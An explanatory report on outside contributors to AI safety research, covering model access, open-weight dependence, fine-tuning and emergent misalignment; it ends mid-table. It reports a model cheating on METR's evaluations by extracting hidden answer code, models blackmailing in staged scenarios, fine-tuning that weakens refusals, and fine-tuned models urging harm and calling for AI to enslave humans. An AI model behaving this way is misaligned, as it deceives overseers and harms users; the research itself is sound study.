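# How open-source developers and startups contribute to AI safety research

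## Who does AI safety work outside the big labs, and what access do they have?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. These harms range from a chatbot's bad medical advice to help with building weapons and systems that act against their operators' wishes. Some researchers measure what a model can do. Others look inside it to find out why it behaves as it does, or build filters and training methods to prevent harm. The companies that train the most capable current models, known as frontier models, employ teams for all of this work. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five big companies, and under 1% at one of them.

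Much other safety work happens outside these companies, among hobbyists, volunteer collectives, nonprofits, startups and universities. Supporters of open AI development argue that these groups make AI safer by finding and fixing problems that the big labs miss or have little reason to look for. They conclude that rules that burden these groups hinder safety work, even when lawmakers intend the rules to improve safety.

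Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the state's governor vetoed, relied on this argument. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) make it carefully in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. They argue that openness can improve safety by letting independent people scrutinise models and fix problems locally, though they admit large gaps in the available tests and defences. Several of them work for organisations that publish models openly, so they have a stake in the answer. However, anyone who downloads a model can also remove its guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse some requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists benefits of openly published models as well as risks, including a greater potential for misuse.

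### Basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often many billions of them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and use them to run or modify it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also requires enough code, and a full enough account of the design, to run the model on any input. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's app or programming interface. ChatGPT users, for example, are talking to a product that combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and sometimes a web search, and they cannot tell which part produced a given answer.

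People disagree about what "open-source" means. In the strict sense, an open-source model is an open-weight model released under a free licence, with enough code and information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. Companies often use the label for much less, which *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) calls "openwashing", a term borrowed from earlier critics. The framework lists 17 components of a full release and separates what a developer releases from what the licence permits. GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, passes the licence test because it carries a standard software licence, but some well-meant projects fail, including BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, whose licence restricts how people may use it. The paper also cites a count in which nearly 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had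 no licence, which leaves developers with no clear permission to do anything with those models.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, and one good graphics card is enough for a small model. People use it to teach a model medical vocabulary or a new language, but the same technique can weaken a model's refusals.

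A flaw is any defect in an AI system's behaviour or software that could cause harm, such as a chatbot's tendency to invent drug dosages. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. For example, an AI assistant has a vulnerability if a stranger can make it leak private files by planting text on a web page.

### The outside contributors

Hobbyist fine-tuners are probably the largest group and the hardest to describe. François and colleagues report that Hugging Face held 1.57 million repositories of generative models in November 2024, up from 160,000 in January 2023. Few of these have any safety purpose, and nobody keeps a register of the ones that do. Hobbyists who do work on safety sometimes seek funding on Manifund, a site where individuals and small teams ask donors to fund projects. One recent proposal there, *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, starts from the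 finding that models become safer when researchers add suitable documents to the first and longest stage of training, but that the effect can fade in later stages. The project would change what the model is rewarded for during that first stage, then publish training recipes for open-weight models. It is an ambitious plan for a small team, and it has no results yet.

EleutherAI is an open research collective that three people founded in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, for anyone who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in public. It became a nonprofit institute in 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers. Most of the work still happens on the public Discord server, where being an employee makes little difference. Its safety research covers safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and behavioural failures such as deception and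 sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). EleutherAI also runs a five-week online summer programme for people with little research experience. By its own account, the programme began with no budget, from a conversation in the server's off-topic channel.

Nonprofit evaluators test frontier models and publish what they find. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which reported in June 2026 on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It gave the model a series of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than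 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement, and relied partly on other evidence to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

Safety and security startups sell testing and protection. Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million in May 2026. In its announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company says that 11 recent system cards (the documents that labs publish alongside new models) cite its evaluations. It also runs Arena, an ongoing red-teaming competition in which more than 15,000 people test AI systems by trying to make them fail. Gray Swan uses their attacks to train its commercial products.

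Academics take part in nearly all of this work. Michaelov and colleagues are a typical group, with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three other universities, and one from EleutherAI. EleutherAI also co-founded a coalition on AI testing methods with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh.

### Where the borders blur

Groups outside the big labs can still depend on them to varying degrees, most obviously for money. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to every third party that assesses its models, in cash or as free use of the models, and that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline. METR relies on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, so it has no fee to lose, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them and would be affected if they withdrew it.

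Control over publication may matter more than payment. OpenAI's assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR said that it understood this review as a check for confidential material and had changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. By contrast, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models "no company involvement". The Chinese developers of these models publish the weights, which gave METR a kind of independence it did not have under its contract with OpenAI.

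Some people and companies outside the big labs also have ties to them. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, chairs the OpenAI Foundation committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, and OpenAI uses Gray Swan's platform. These ties are relevant to anyone reading Gray Swan's findings on OpenAI models, though nothing in the record suggests that they have biased a test result. Promptfoo began in 2024 as an open-source tool for testing AI applications and became a startup with a commercial platform. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version. Other small firms do joint research with a lab. For example, the software company AE Studio (2026) has worked with Anthropic on ways to make open-weight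 models safer.

This complicates the political argument a little, because a law that burdens a volunteer with a downloaded model would have different effects from one that burdens a startup under contract to OpenAI. The startup at least has a large customer whose lawyers might help it.

### Levels of access

What outsiders can learn about a model depends heavily on how much access they have. Specialists distinguish black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (some view of the internals) and white-box access (everything, including the ability to retrain the model by any method). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what testers can do at each level. Combining this scheme with Michaelov and colleagues' analysis of what different kinds of research need gives roughly five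 levels of access.

| Access | What a researcher can do | What the researcher still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Show that a behaviour can occur | Any view of hidden instructions and filters, or control over which version answers |
| Programming interface | Send prompts in bulk, adjust some settings, measure how often a behaviour occurs | The model's internals; assurance that the same version will be there next year |
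| Fine-tuning interface | Train the model on new examples and see whether its guardrails hold | The weights themselves, and free choice of data and training method |
| Full weights | Keep a fixed copy, read and alter its internal activity, retrain it by any method | Knowledge of what the model learned from |
| Weights with training data | Trace behaviour back to the data; change the data, train again and compare | Often, the computing power to do so |

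Lower levels of access are more useful than they look. One good example is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, and a researcher can get it through a chat window. General claims are harder to support this way. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, which other researchers ran on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scores differed by as much as 60% between versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 half of the test. Researchers who download a model's weights can keep using the same version. According to Michaelov and colleagues, weights are also the only way to study a model's internal mechanisms, so the argument about safety costs is strongest for whatever share of the field depends on them.

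Access to training data also lets researchers run controlled experiments on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and its partners filtered the data before training so that the model never learned certain dangerous material. The Singapore Consensus reports that filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later through fine-tuning as safeguards added after training did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to biology models. It reports that, in a range of models trained without viral proteins, all but the smallest got worse at modelling viral proteins while keeping their performance on the rest. Both experiments required control over the training data, which neither a chat window nor finished weights can provide.

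The owner of a frontier model decides who gets access beyond the public interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third parties' grey- and white-box access as currently highly limited. By this standard, METR had generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol, since it received both a version without guardrails and the model's raw written reasoning through an API. Charnock and colleagues would still class this as black-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* counts access to the reasoning as grey-box.

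Outside testers also get little time. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less, according to Charnock and colleagues, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. The code is one example of regulation pushing labs to give outsiders more access. Companies have reasons to limit access, since a tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or reverse-engineer parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think, based on practice in other industries, that controlled interfaces and on-site work can handle most of the risk.

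Outside researchers can get full access to open-weight models without asking a lab, but the models they study this way are usually a little behind the most capable systems. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August on a UK government estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills.

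Researchers also need hardware to use a model's weights. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model for harmful abilities to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. The company asked outside assessors to review its methods instead of repeating the experiments, because few organisations beyond the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise to run them. OpenAI changed the final procedure after adopting some of the assessors' recommendations, and it published its reasons for rejecting the others.

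## How much AI safety research depends on open models?

Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights and some needs no model at all, but nobody has directly counted how much belongs to each kind. The closest evidence comes from a review of how researchers in general use open-weight models and an attempt to score several hundred safety papers by how much they relied on frontier models.

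### What researchers do with weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) wrote *The Use of Open Models in Research* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They catalogued what researchers do with open-weight models and asked which of these uses a closed model would also allow. They picked eight model families, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama-3 (2024). For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, and kept those that needed the weights. They excluded papers that only mentioned a model or only prompted it, since prompting also works on closed models. This left 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers on closed models, nearly all about GPT-4 or Claude 3, and found 137 that had used one.

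They ended up with eight uses. Five require weights, two mostly do, and prompting does not.

| Use | What the researcher does | Needs weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new examples | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Studies the model's internal numbers and activity | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrinks the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware | Yes | 27% |
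| Modification | Changes the model in some other way, for instance to resist attacks | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Trains the model on a large body of general text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merges models, or joins a language model to one that handles images | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measures how the model runs on particular devices | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Sends inputs and reads outputs | No | Left out by design |

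Many papers did several of these things, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Some rows of the table have little to do with safety. Compression matters here mainly because it lets people run a model on one graphics card instead of several. Fine-tuning, examination and modification matter much more. For example, a group in Singapore searched Llama-2 and Mistral models for the layers most important to safe behaviour, then edited those layers so that the models resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its guardrails) while still handling ordinary requests. This work requires reading and changing the model's internals, which nobody can do through a chat window.

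Researchers can still do a lot with prompting. In the closed-model sample, they used it to test for bias, false statements and misread images. One team estimated a model's confidence from its text output alone, and did not do significantly worse than methods with full access to the internals. The team found that models tend to be overconfident, and wrote that more access would have removed some of the restrictions they faced.

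Miller and colleagues say that fine-tuning only "mostly" needs weights because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface. They found eight papers that had used OpenAI's service. One fine-tuned both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 and found that a handful of bad examples could weaken a model's refusals, and that harmless training data could too. The service was good enough for that experiment, but it capped the training data at 512 megabytes, offered only a few settings and didn't show what changed inside the model. Most of the fine-tuning papers in the open-weight sample could not have used it.

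OpenAI is phasing out even this limited option. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and in July it cut off organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14. Miller and colleagues based their assessment of what closed models allow on OpenAI's service, so a repeat of their study next year would probably have to move fine-tuning closer to "yes".

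The need for open weights depends partly on what companies choose to sell. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) proposed that labs give vetted researchers deeper access through special research interfaces, which would serve many of the same purposes as open weights with less risk of misuse. They acknowledged that researchers who depend on a company's permission can do honest work and still study only what the company allows. Miller and colleagues expect companies to keep access narrow anyway, to protect their intellectual property and revenue.

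The CSET study's 258 papers are examples and cannot show what share of research needs weights, because the study started from papers on open-weight models and kept only those that needed the weights. It also covers language-model research of every kind, including models fine-tuned for chemistry tasks and software that helps radiologists write reports on chest X-rays.

### How often safety research needs a frontier model

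An analysis posted on an online forum in September 2026 covers only safety research. It tests a claim that leaders of frontier labs have made for years, that progress on safety requires work on the most capable models. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence. The analysis includes 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, collected using three yearly editions of a broad review of technical safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 for how much their central results depended on frontier models, and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

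A score of 1 means the result does not depend on running AI models. One example is *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a set of definitions and proofs about systems that do well on a stated goal while failing at the intended one. A score of 2 means older, smaller or specialised models were enough. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) scores 2 because the largest model it used was a version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, or weights.

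A paper scores 3 if better models strengthened the work but were not necessary for it. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would resort to blackmail in staged scenarios. It included some of the leading models of the day, but DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the author counts as below the frontier, blackmailed in 79% of trials of the main scenario. A paper scores 4 if the work required a frontier model. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) scores 4 because its main result, a model that reasons about written safety rules before it answers, came from OpenAI's then-unreleased o1, and the study did not establish it with any weaker model.

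Only 13 of the 477 contributions (2.7%) scored 4, and 32.9% scored 3. The other 64.4% did not need frontier models, with 59 scoring 1 and 248 scoring 2. Many of the papers in that 64.4% may still have used a frontier model, since the score depends on whether the central result required one.

These numbers are evidence against the view that outsiders need the latest models to do useful safety research. They are weaker evidence about how much research depends on open-weight models, because a paper can also earn a 2 with an old closed model. A count of which models the papers used is more helpful. Of the 330 papers whose models are known, 64.2% used both open-weight and closed models and 25.8% used only open-weight ones, so 90% used at least one open-weight model. Another 8.2% used only closed models through a public interface, and 1.8% used only a lab's internal models.

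A paper can use an open model without needing it, though. A comparison of ten chatbots, for example, may include Llama for completeness and would lose little without it. The need is clearer in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which accounts for 104 of the scored papers. Most of this work requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers can rarely get for a closed model. So a fifth of the sample is a reasonable low guess for the share that needs open weights. The true share could be lower because lab employees can look inside their own closed models, or higher because many papers in other subfields fine-tune open-weight models.

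The subfields differ so much that averages across AI safety research can mislead. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the interpretability papers. Among papers on evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do and how they behave, 62.5% scored 3. Control and monitoring had the largest share of papers that strictly needed frontier models, at 8.9%. Researchers in this subfield design ways to supervise a model that might be working against them, and these methods are hard to test on a model too weak to cause trouble.

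The field isn't becoming more dependent on frontier models, either. The share of work scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, probably because researchers began to study newly available, capable chat models. It has barely changed since. The share that strictly needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, although both figures are based on very few papers.

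### The most-cited work looks different

A separate analysis covered the top quarter of papers by citations per year, those with at least 45.8, because the few papers that matter most could all have come from frontier labs even if the average paper did not.

| | All papers | Highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Did not need a frontier model (score 1 or 2) | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Gained from a frontier model (score 3) | 32.9% | 47.9% |
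| Needed a frontier model (score 4) | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Involved a frontier lab | 36.3% | 52.0% |
| Used only open-weight models | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| Used only closed models, through an interface | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Used both open-weight and closed models | 64.2% | 72.0% |

AI labs contributed to about a third of the papers in the dataset and half of the highly cited ones. Work done only on open-weight models is half as common among the highly cited papers as overall. These figures are the dataset's best evidence against the claim that outsiders using downloaded models do most of the important safety research.

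These figures do not show that access to frontier models caused the difference. Labs also have more money, more computing power and a much larger audience, any of which could raise citations. A paper counted as lab work if even one of the organisations behind it was a frontier lab, so the 52.0% includes collaborations with universities and nonprofits. And 47.3% of the labs' own papers scored 1 or 2, so researchers with the best access often produced results that did not depend on it.

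In the rows on model use, papers that used only closed models through an interface are slightly more common among highly cited papers. The larger gain is in papers that used both closed and open-weight models, presumably because readers trust a finding more when it holds for models from several companies. About 85% of the highly cited papers with known models used at least one open-weight model. Losing those models would hurt this work too, though less than research done on open-weight models alone.

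### How far to trust the scores

A language model scored the papers, and the author checked only ten of its scores by hand, agreeing with five. The five disagreements were all over whether a paper deserved a 2 or a 3. The language model gave the higher score in four of them, so the 32.9% figure for work that gained from better models may well be too high. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so the most important category was not checked.

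In a second, more reassuring test, the author had the language model score the same 100 papers under three versions of the instructions, one leaning towards the labs' view and one against it. The share scoring 1 or 2 ranged from 53% to 65%. Even the version that favoured the labs put only 5% of papers in the top category, and the other two put none there. The exact figure of 2.7% means little, but top-category papers do seem to be rare in this sample.

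The sample is a bigger problem, because it contains only what the editors of three reviews noticed and thought worth listing. More than half of the scored items date from 2025. The sample also excludes unpublished work inside frontier labs, where research that depends on frontier models is most likely to happen. The true share across all safety research could therefore be much higher than 2.7%, but people outside the labs have no way to measure it.

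Citations are also a rough measure of worth. Work on fashionable topics or by famous authors gets cited more, and scholarly databases often miss the reports and blog posts in which much safety research appears. The author found citation counts for only 409 of the 521 items.

The scores can also understate how much a paper depended on a frontier model, because they reflect only whether its result can be established on a weaker model, not whether anyone would have thought to look for it there. A researcher might first notice a behaviour in the newest model and then find it in older ones. The paper would score 3 or lower even though the newest model prompted the discovery. The dataset cannot show how often this happens.

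### Questions that weights alone cannot answer

Michaelov and colleagues examine what access to a model researchers need for different kinds of claim. They find closed models sufficient for producing solutions that people can check, such as mathematical proofs, and for showing that a behaviour can occur. For most other claims, they think researchers need at least the weights, though researchers cannot answer every question about a model from the weights alone.

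With the weights, a tester can run a model without the hidden instructions and filters of a chat product. If a chatbot built on an open-weight model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester can find out whether the model itself learned to refuse. The tester can also see the probability that the model assigns to every possible next word. This matters in uses like medical diagnosis, where a doctor needs to know how close the second most likely answer was to the first. Asking the chatbot for a percentage is not a substitute, because a model cannot look up its own probabilities and may make up a plausible number.

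A model's weights do not show where its behaviour came from. If a model does well on a safety test, it may have learned to behave safely, or its training data may have included the test. Researchers may need the training data to tell which. They need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, to find out when a behaviour appeared. They may also need several models trained from the same recipe with different random starting points to find out whether the behaviour was a fluke. Even *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which counts independent checks of developers' claims among the benefits of open weights, concedes that nobody can fully reproduce a model's training without the data and code.

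Few models come with all of this. Michaelov and colleagues name EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. None of the eight model families in the CSET study has public training data, partly because Miller and colleagues chose models for their popularity and test scores. The study's list of uses therefore misses research that only the most open models allow. A law or company policy that kept weights available but made developers disclose less about their data would harm this research, even though most of the uses CSET lists would still be possible.

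For some safety questions, a closed model is the right thing to study. Researchers who want to know how commercial chatbots affect their hundreds of millions of users should test those products, including their hidden filters, because results from a downloaded model are a poor substitute. Michaelov and colleagues generally advise using an open-weight model whenever possible, but they make an exception for this kind of research.

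### Old weights and new weights

Much of the research that needs weights can use those of older models. In the CSET sample, 49 papers needed the weights of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) found a similar preference for small models in 74,029 papers on language technology. Since 2023, 53.6% of these papers have used an open-weight model and 47.8% a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters, and the most popular ones included Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3.1, all from 2023 or 2024.

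Researchers can keep using open models for as long as they have a copy, whatever happens to future releases. Closed models are much less dependable for research because their owners can shut them down. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of papers using closed models relied on at least one version that its owner had since marked for retirement or shut down, and 34.3% relied on at least one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from the three companies had been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

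Old weights are probably enough for much of interpretability research. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that lack of access to the largest models was not holding interpretability back, because its methods were too immature to work on them. The low scores for interpretability in the 2026 dataset are consistent with this, but methods have improved since 2023, which weakens the argument. Even in 2023, small models could not replace large ones for research on abilities that appear only in larger models.

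Other work also needs recent models. *Agentic Misalignment* showed that blackmail was not limited to frontier models by testing DeepSeek-R1, which was only months old. A model below the frontier can still be very capable and very recent, and GPT-2 could not have taken DeepSeek-R1's place. Newly released open-weight models also need to be tested for how dangerous they could become in the wrong hands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for testing them under malicious fine-tuning, which must be repeated for each important release. Much of this testing would be unnecessary if the developer had kept the weights private.

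Researchers move to new models fairly quickly when they can. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers 157,446 papers from across the sciences that used language models. Among papers that used several model families, the share using Meta's Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in the first half of 2026, while the share using Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 62.1%. Among 2026 papers that used a single family, 44.0% chose an open-weight one, and about three-fifths of those used a model from a Chinese developer. Outside researchers now depend heavily on a few Chinese companies for up-to-date weights, and those companies could stop publishing them at any time.

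Many researchers also lack the hardware for the largest open-weight models. Dong and colleagues found that in 2026 a few institutions still dominated research on models with more than 70 billion parameters, more so than research on smaller models. Shared facilities can help. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart give researchers free access to the internals of widely used open-weight models.

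## What have fine-tuners and small groups discovered about how models behave?

Small groups can rarely afford to train a large language model from scratch, but many can afford to fine-tune someone else's and watch how its behaviour changes. This work has produced some of the more surprising findings in recent safety research. A few groups have also trained smaller models of their own to test whether different training data makes a model safer.

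### How fine-tuning works

A fine-tuning dataset is a list of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the trainer wants. Someone building a medical assistant might collect a few thousand patients' questions with good replies. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the desired answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly that answer.

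Training raises this probability by lowering a number called the loss, which is its negative logarithm:

loss = −log p(desired answer | prompt)

If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so the loss is highest for answers the model gave a very low probability. For longer answers, the loss is the sum of the tokens' losses.

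The training software then calculates the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. The software repeats this with the next few examples, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

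The fine-tuning loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so it doesn't directly limit how the model's answers to other questions change. Most of the surprises fine-tuners have found are in those other answers.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the computer has to hold each weight along with its gradient and usually two running averages. This is too much for a single graphics card once a model has many billions of weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory.

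Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank adaptation leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the software trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W contains. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so it can be added to W. A correction of this form can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions, but that is usually enough. The method did as well as full fine-tuning or better on the four models in *LoRA*.

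*BaLoRA* (2026), which builds on the method, describes the usual procedure. B starts as all zeros, so the correction BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training changes only A and B. Afterwards the user permanently adds BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, low-rank adaptation cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000. It cut the memory needed by only a factor of three, because the frozen weights still take up memory. Even that saving lets hobbyists and small nonprofits run dozens of fine-tuning experiments on smaller models.

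### The discovery of emergent misalignment

The best-known finding from this kind of work came from Truthful AI, a small nonprofit that Owain Evans started in Berkeley, California. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the finding grew out of research by Evans, Jan Betley and their colleagues on whether models can describe their own habits. After they fine-tuned models on examples of people choosing gambles over safe payments, one model described its approach to decisions as "bold", although the training data never mentioned risk.

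Betley and his colleagues next fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. When they asked the model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. For its own alignment (roughly, how well its goals fit with human values), it answered 40. These ratings made them suspicious. Betley's wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. Then they tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, and the model recommended taking expired medication. It also praised Nazis and, when asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, answered that AIs should enslave humans.

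The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and his colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. They posted their paper in February 2025, and *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

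Their control experiments rule out several mundane explanations. Evans (2025) described three of these experiments in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given that April. Fine-tuning a model on secure code produced no misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it. In another version, the assistant gave insecure code to users who had requested it for a stated reason, such as teaching. This produced almost no misalignment, which suggests that the problem came from harming an unsuspecting user rather than from the insecure code itself. The team also compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model mostly refused such requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than the other model, which is the opposite of the pattern that weakened guardrails would have produced.

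The effect varied a lot between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it less often than GPT-4o, and the small GPT-4o mini did not show it unless the researchers asked for code. The newer GPT-4.1 showed it more strongly. Open-weight models also gave misaligned answers. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, did so when the questions resembled the coding examples. A dataset of number sequences that included values like 666 had a similar effect.

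Evans's explanation is based on the training loss. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to put a security hole in a beginner's program, so each training step can lower the loss by making the assistant slightly more malicious. Being malicious only about code would lower the loss just as well, but the dataset has no examples of the assistant behaving decently elsewhere, so nothing in the training limits the malice to code.

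Betley and his colleagues got their main result by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's service, so the discovery did not depend on open weights. The problem also appeared in open-weight models, which showed that it was not peculiar to one company. Outsiders will be unable to repeat the GPT-4o experiment once OpenAI's service closes to new fine-tuning jobs.

### Smaller models and a look inside

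In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their colleagues, whose work Quanta credits to Imperial College London, reproduced the effect in much smaller open-weight models. Instead of code, they trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, but 99% of its answers were coherent, so incoherence does not explain the misalignment.

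The group also reduced the fine-tuning to a rank-1 correction of a single matrix, which would mean training 8,192 numbers for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix above. In a companion study that required access to the models' weights, Soligo and colleagues found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controlled the behaviour. Pushing a normal model along this direction made it misaligned, and removing the direction from several misaligned models made them better behaved.

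Wang and colleagues work at OpenAI, so they could look inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many components, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. They compared 2.1 million components before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked out the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the nasty ones.

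They also found the effect under more conditions. Training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects produced it, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was just as susceptible. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers also produced the effect, even though a reward contains much less information than a written example.

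Their most useful results for fine-tuners concern bad training data and how to repair misaligned models. Misalignment appeared when 25% of a health dataset was wrong, but only at 75% for a code dataset. The toxic-persona component became more active with only 5% bad data, before ordinary tests detected anything, so it might serve as an early warning. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%.

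No outsider could have examined GPT-4o's internals this way, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn carried out a similar analysis on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They also found components for deception, sarcasm and manipulation, and by strengthening a single component they could make a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. As an additional step, they searched a million web documents from an openly published training corpus for the likely sources of these components, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The study is one of the stronger recent results from a small academic group, and it required both open weights and open data.

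### How well the finding has held up

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Davi Bastos Costa and Renato Vicente repeated the insecure-code experiment on larger and newer models. They work at a University of São Paulo research hub named after the technology company TELUS Digital. They fine-tuned GPT models through OpenAI's interface and open-weight Qwen models with low-rank adaptation. GPT-4o then scored each model's answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

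| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
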